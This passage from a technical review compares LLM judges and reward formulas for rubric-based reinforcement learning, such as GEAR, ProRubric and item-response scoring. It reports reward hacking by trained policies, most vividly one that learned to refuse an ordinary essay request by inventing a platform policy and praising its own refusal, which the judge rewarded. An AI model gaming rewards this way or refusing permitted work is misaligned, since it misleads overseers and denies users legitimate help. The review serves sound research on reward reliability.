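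The mix doesn't explain everything. When Peng and colleagues kept the code and replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, the judge's accuracy on style and content was only 2.8 points lower on the fixed test, but the trained policy scored 7.6 points lower on IFEval and 5.5 points lower on Multi-IF. They suggest that QwQ-32B's step-by-step reasoning helps because the judge had to decide in one pass whether a response met all the style and content requirements. That is plausible for the reward, but most of IFEval consists of requirements that code checked in both runs, so the size of the drop there remains puzzling.

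A smaller judge can retain much of the benefit. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgments. The policy trained with this judge scored 80.0 on IFEval and 52.7 on Multi-IF, compared with 77.1 and 49.0 for the policy whose judge was the same model without that training. On CFBench, the first policy scored 70 and the second 72.

### Less accurate, but more useful

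Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a sharper mismatch between accuracy and training results in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They compared a checklist-based judge with specialised reward models, which learn from human preferences to give each response one overall score. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test of how often a method picks the better of two responses.

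In the checklist method, Qwen2.5-72B scored responses from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and code checked the criteria that could be verified automatically. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses instead of the rewards used in GRPO. In the results below, FollowBench and InFoBench test instruction following, and AlpacaEval tests general conversation, with scores adjusted for response length.

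| Source of the preference | RewardBench, reasoning | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 98.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 97.3 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | not tested | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklists | 88.5 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

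The checklist judge was about nine points less accurate than the reward models on reasoning and about 20 points less accurate on safety, but the policy trained with it followed instructions best. The checklist judge was also the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the study. Training with the Skywork reward model still gave better results on general conversation.

RewardBench is also the wrong test for this purpose, because choosing the better solution to a reasoning problem is a different skill from checking whether a response meets the user's requirements. The comparison shows that general accuracy at picking the better response doesn't predict instruction-following results, but not that a judge with more wrong verdicts on the training criteria would train a better policy.

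A more direct comparison used the same 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, with and without a checklist. The policy trained with the checklist, which splits the instruction into criteria, did better on every benchmark in the table. For one translation request, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish sentence and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it scored them 95.2 and 0.

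Checklists led to their own form of reward hacking. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct, relevant answer in a suitable tone.

### Equal agreement, opposite results

Two judges can perform equally well on a test drawn from the same kind of data as the training prompts and still lead to different training results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. The judges gave each response a single score from 0 to 9 rather than a verdict on each criterion. Agreement with the reference is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect.

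| Judge used in training | Agreement | Result according to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, learned from the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | kept improving |
| 8B, learned only from the reference's marks | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 8B, learned from the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | kept improving |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | reward hacking |

The first two judges have almost the same agreement, as do the last two, but within each pair the policies went in opposite directions. The rubric raised the 14B judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but didn't prevent reward hacking.

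Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that even the apparent successes were failures. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays, made up the text of that policy and praised its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave this response the top mark. The model used this strategy in all 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected, and changing the judge's prompt didn't stop it from working.

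GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, also overrated the policy, preferring it to the baseline model in 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons, close to o3's 92.4%. So training with the reasoning judges raised the policy's scores from the reference judge, but those scores no longer measured quality.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in the medical and science runs, where it agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts and the policy found no comparable trick. The judge may have been harder to fool because it checked specific criteria. An invented refusal wouldn't easily meet a criterion that requires a list of symptoms, for example. Training length may also matter, since scores in Liu and colleagues' runs rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while the longest medical run ended at step 475. The two studies used different training settings, so their step counts aren't directly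 comparable, and neither study tested these explanations.

### What a fixed test can predict

Large differences in judges' accuracy seem to affect training results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which judges compared answers with a known correct answer. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

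Those thresholds don't apply to rubrics. In the science run, the weak judge agreed with the panel on only 76% of verdicts, but the panel's score for the policy still rose by about five points. One wrong verdict changes only part of a rubric reward, whereas a wrong verdict on a final answer reverses the whole reward. The studies also measured accuracy against different references, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

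Smaller differences in judges' accuracy on a fixed test are weak evidence of which judge will train the better policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker for mathematical answers that was far more accurate than an older one on a fixed test but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A fixed test can't include the responses that the policy will learn to write during training.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and testing language-model judges with text designed to fool them. Among the studies in this section, Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to following the first recommendation, but their exploitation rate measures only false positives among newly credited criteria.

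## Combining verdicts so that single errors matter less

A developer who can't get a better judge can still change the formula that turns its verdicts into a reward. A new formula may limit how much one wrong verdict changes the reward, or withhold credit that a response shouldn't get even when every verdict is right.

Judging each checklist item separately already gives some protection, because errors on different items partly cancel when the verdicts are averaged. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained the model Command R7B to follow instructions, using either one judgment per checklist item or a single judgment of the whole response. The checklist outperformed the single judgment when the judgments were noisier, as the paper's error analysis predicts.

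Asking the same judge for a verdict several times helps less. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges grade chatbot conversations three or five times. Combining the repeated judgments raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of these changes.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

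The landlord's rubric has no criterion for the day of the shut-off. If we add one, an email that says Friday instead of Thursday fails it, but a weighted sum still credits the email for giving both hours, which are useless on the wrong day. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false credit propagation* for cases like this, where a criterion adds credit or a penalty even though the condition it depends on has failed.

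Their remedy, published in June, is GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards). Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and lists which criteria depend on which. Each dependency gets a *retention factor* λ, the share of a criterion's credit that survives if its condition fails:

- 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, where the criterion still has some value alone
- 0.2 for a strong prerequisite
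- 0 for an activation, where the criterion applies only if the condition holds

During training, the judge gives each criterion a probability p of being met. GEAR then adjusts it:

adjusted probability = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here q is the adjusted probability of the condition. A criterion with several conditions gets one bracket for each. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with adjusted probabilities in place of verdicts.

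For example, a rubric could give 8 points for the right day, 8 for both hours and 4 for the advice to fill a jug. The hours criterion depends strongly on the day criterion, and the jug criterion depends weakly on it. If the judge gives the day a probability of 0 and the other two a probability of 1, the hours criterion keeps 0.2 of its credit and the jug criterion keeps 0.6. The reward is (0 + 8 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6)/20, or 0.20. *Hard gating* removes all credit from a criterion if the judge rejects the criterion it depends on.

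| Day in the email | Judge's probability for the day | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday (wrong) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Thursday (right) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Thursday (right) | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Friday (wrong) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An email that says Thursday should score 1.00. If the judge wrongly rejects the day, a flat sum takes off only the 8 points for that criterion. Hard gating also removes the credit for the hours and the jug, although the judge was right about both. GEAR reduces the credit for those criteria too, but by less, and the loss is smaller if the judge is unsure of its wrong verdict. No formula helps when the judge confidently accepts an email that says Friday.

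Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, using the same judge for all three formulas. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs:

| Reward | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.9 points. Shuffling the dependencies at random lowered the HealthBench score to 55.8, so the dependencies themselves matter. A simpler method, which writes the condition into the text of each dependent criterion and keeps the flat sum, raised the average over the three benchmarks from 66.4 to 69.9. This is more than half of the gain from GEAR, which averaged 72.6.

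Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating did worse because noisy verdicts removed valid credit. They didn't vary the judge's accuracy to test this, but one of their measurements supports it. They looked at pairs in which the judge had accepted both a criterion and its condition. Hard gating should leave the criterion's credit intact in these pairs, yet the criterion kept only 19% of it on average, presumably because the judge had rejected something else that the criterion or its condition depended on. Under GEAR, it kept 27%. On cases that people had labelled, the criterion kept 23% under hard gating and 65% under GEAR.

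GEAR also depends on the list of dependencies being right. Two annotators checked 180 of them and found 91.7% valid, but nobody measured how many were missing. The instructions for building the list include an example that shows how a dependency could be wrong. It penalizes recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy only if the response "mentions the patient is pregnant". If that condition is applied literally, a response that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug escapes the penalty.

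### Gating that helped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports that strict grouping improves training, which seems to contradict the result for hard gating. The paper addresses a problem that Mahmoud and colleagues had also found, in which a medical policy improves on its rubric but gives worse answers. They traced this to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, because a policy that misses the decisive advice can make up the points by meeting easier criteria.

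In a test on 300 untrained answers, naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, for example that the response must not delay urgent care. The training judge was Doubao-mini throughout. For Qwen3-4B, the paper reports the score on HealthBench's own rubrics and on separate criteria that physicians agreed on:

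| Policy | HealthBench rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria in their original wording, without failure clauses, recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score on the ungrouped list recovered nearly 40%, about as much as ProRubric. So the benefit may come from no longer awarding points for each criterion separately, rather than from strict groups.

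Lv and colleagues apply their gate after collecting separate verdicts, letting one cancel others, while ProRubric's judge reads the whole group of criteria and returns a single verdict. If a developer instead multiplied four separate verdicts, each with a sensitivity of 0.95, a response that met all four criteria would lose the group's points 18.5% of the time. A single verdict avoids that multiplication, but if the judge wrongly fails the group, the response still loses all of the group's points.

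The failure clauses also add requirements, so they can supply some criteria that the original rubric lacked. Changing the formula alone can't do this.

### Inferring quality from the whole pattern

Exam designers have long used *item response theory* to estimate a student's ability from questions of different difficulty. In the September 2026 paper that also tested corrupted verdicts, Yazdani and colleagues apply it to rubrics. Each response has an unknown quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b, the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting it, and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply that chance rises with quality:

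probability that the verdict is yes = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of z that maximises

log(probability of verdict 1) + … + log(probability of verdict n) − z²/2

The last term keeps the estimate close to the average quality, 0, unless the verdicts provide evidence against it.

If three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1 each, a response credited with all three gets a reward of 1.07. If the judge rejects only the hardest criterion, the reward is 0.34. If it rejects only the easiest, the reward is 0.25, because good responses rarely fail an easy criterion. A reward equal to the fraction of criteria satisfied would be 0.67 in both cases. A false negative on an easy criterion can therefore lower the reward more than one on a hard criterion. The protection against errors comes from discrimination.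 If the verdicts on a criterion are only weakly related to the verdicts on the other criteria, its estimated discrimination falls and its errors count for less.

A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and learns from new verdicts as the policy changes. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of criteria met on four datasets was 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for GRPO with the usual weighted reward. The other two policies showed no similar gain, with differences of −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had one training run, and the published intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs, so even the 1.7-point gain for Qwen3.5-4B could partly be luck.

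The median response was shorter with the method than with ordinary GRPO for all 12 combinations of policy and dataset.

Adding the log-probabilities assumes that verdicts on the same response are independent once its quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between verdicts. The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. Among the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% were more strongly related than this assumption allows, compared with the 10% to 12% expected by chance. Adding the log-probabilities therefore counts two nearly identical criteria as two pieces of evidence, and counts a single misunderstanding twice when it affects both.

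Errors that favour long responses also count several times, which is consistent with the method's weaker result on them in the corrupted-verdict tests. Those tests estimated a and b for each rubric from 48 responses, whereas training uses a network to estimate them.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge can also return its confidence instead of a yes or no. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) score this confidence as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's *reward gain* as its average score when it is met minus its average score when it is unmet. For yes/no verdicts, this is Youden's J. If J is 0.9 for the word limit and 0.3 for the apology, meeting the first raises the average reward three times as much as meeting the second, even with equal weights.

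The obvious fix is to subtract each criterion's average score when unmet and divide by its gain. For yes/no verdicts, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to one criterion at a time. Fan and colleagues tried it with true labels and Mistral-7B as the judge, and counted how often a group of responses came out in exactly the right order:

| Score | Before equalising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|
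| Confidence, PointRubric dataset | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Yes/no, PointRubric dataset | 31.4% | 30.7% |
| Confidence, RubricHub-6 dataset | 14.9% | 12.4% |
| Yes/no, RubricHub-6 dataset | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Equalising lowered three of the four results. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in the criteria that the judge handles worst. The correction removes an average error over many responses, but a ranking within a group depends on individual verdicts. The low yes/no figures partly reflect ties, which count as wrong when the true scores differ.

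Fan and colleagues propose clipping instead. Their method estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group and limits all scores to that range. This restricts how far one wildly overconfident verdict can move the reward. Of the methods they compared, clipping gave the best rankings and, when used as a GRPO reward, the best WritingBench score. It doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong verdict given at ordinary confidence.

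### Leaving some criteria to code

A program can check the landlord's 120-word limit, so that requirement needs no judge. Peng and colleagues' *VerIF* experiments had already shown that checking responses with both code and a language model trains a better policy than using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) repeatedly scored the same responses to 100 prompts and measured how often the reward ranked a response above one that met more of the requirements code can check. Adding code checks made the rewards substantially more reliable on those requirements. The gain from training was modest on average but larger on PreciseIF, a test of precise instructions.

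Many criteria fall between the two, because the value is easy to check but hard for a program to find in free text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) splits the checking between a language model and code when training models that answer questions about images. The language model extracts the value, such as a time, from the response, and code compares it with the correct one. The extractor never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. A language model also judges the criteria that code can't check. It isn't shown the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

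They tested these choices by auditing the reward model and did not train policies with individual choices removed. Alongside ordinary responses, they constructed four kinds of faulty ones, 250 of each. The table shows three of the four kinds. The first column gives accuracy, and the others give false-positive rates.

| Version | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
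|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor also sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The version without code looks slightly better on ordinary responses. Its weakness appears only on faulty responses, which a policy may learn to write during training. Even the full method credits nearly a fifth of the criteria in responses written to fool it. Code can't correct a wrong extraction or reference value.

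Yu and colleagues also rescale each criterion's scores separately within a group of responses before adding them up. If all the scores on a transcription criterion pass a threshold, the worst becomes 0.5 and the best becomes 1, whether they started at 0.90 and 0.99 or at 0.98 and 0.99. Rescaling keeps small, real differences visible, but it enlarges small errors just as much.

A gate then sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under the published formulas, a response that is slightly behind the best in its group on two essential criteria counts as partly meeting both, so its reward is zero.

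Policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. This comparison changes the criteria, the judging and the formula at once, so it doesn't show how much the formula contributed.

### Which judge measured the gain

A formula for combining verdicts may raise the training judge's score by rewarding text that this judge overrates. A second judge with different weaknesses therefore gives a better test of the formula.

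| Comparison | Judge in training | What measured the gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR against flat sum (Lv and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 6.2 on HealthBench (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Same policies, scored again | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 6.3 on HealthBench (both policies) |
| ProRubric against weighted sum (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.8 on physicians' criteria |
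| Item response against weighted sum (Yazdani and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 1.7 on four datasets |
| Robust rubrics against final answers (Yu and colleagues) | Specially trained model | Fixed rules and GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 to 1.7 on 15 benchmarks |

GEAR has the broadest support. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of non-tied cases, although they judged fit to the rubric rather than medical or legal accuracy. The item-response gain has the weakest support because the paper names no judge other than GPT-5.5.

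In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's own family and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the same answers against the physicians' criteria. The share of criteria that the first judge marked as met and DeepSeek marked as unmet rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half after training with the weighted sum.

In a small training run for *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch measured a smaller gain with a second judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on part of AdvancedIF, using an ordinary rubric reward from Gemini 3 Flash. With Gemini as the judge, the average score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, at a checkpoint they had chosen for its score on those same prompts. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the rise was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored newly generated responses, so the smaller gain may reflect the new responses as well as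 the new judge.
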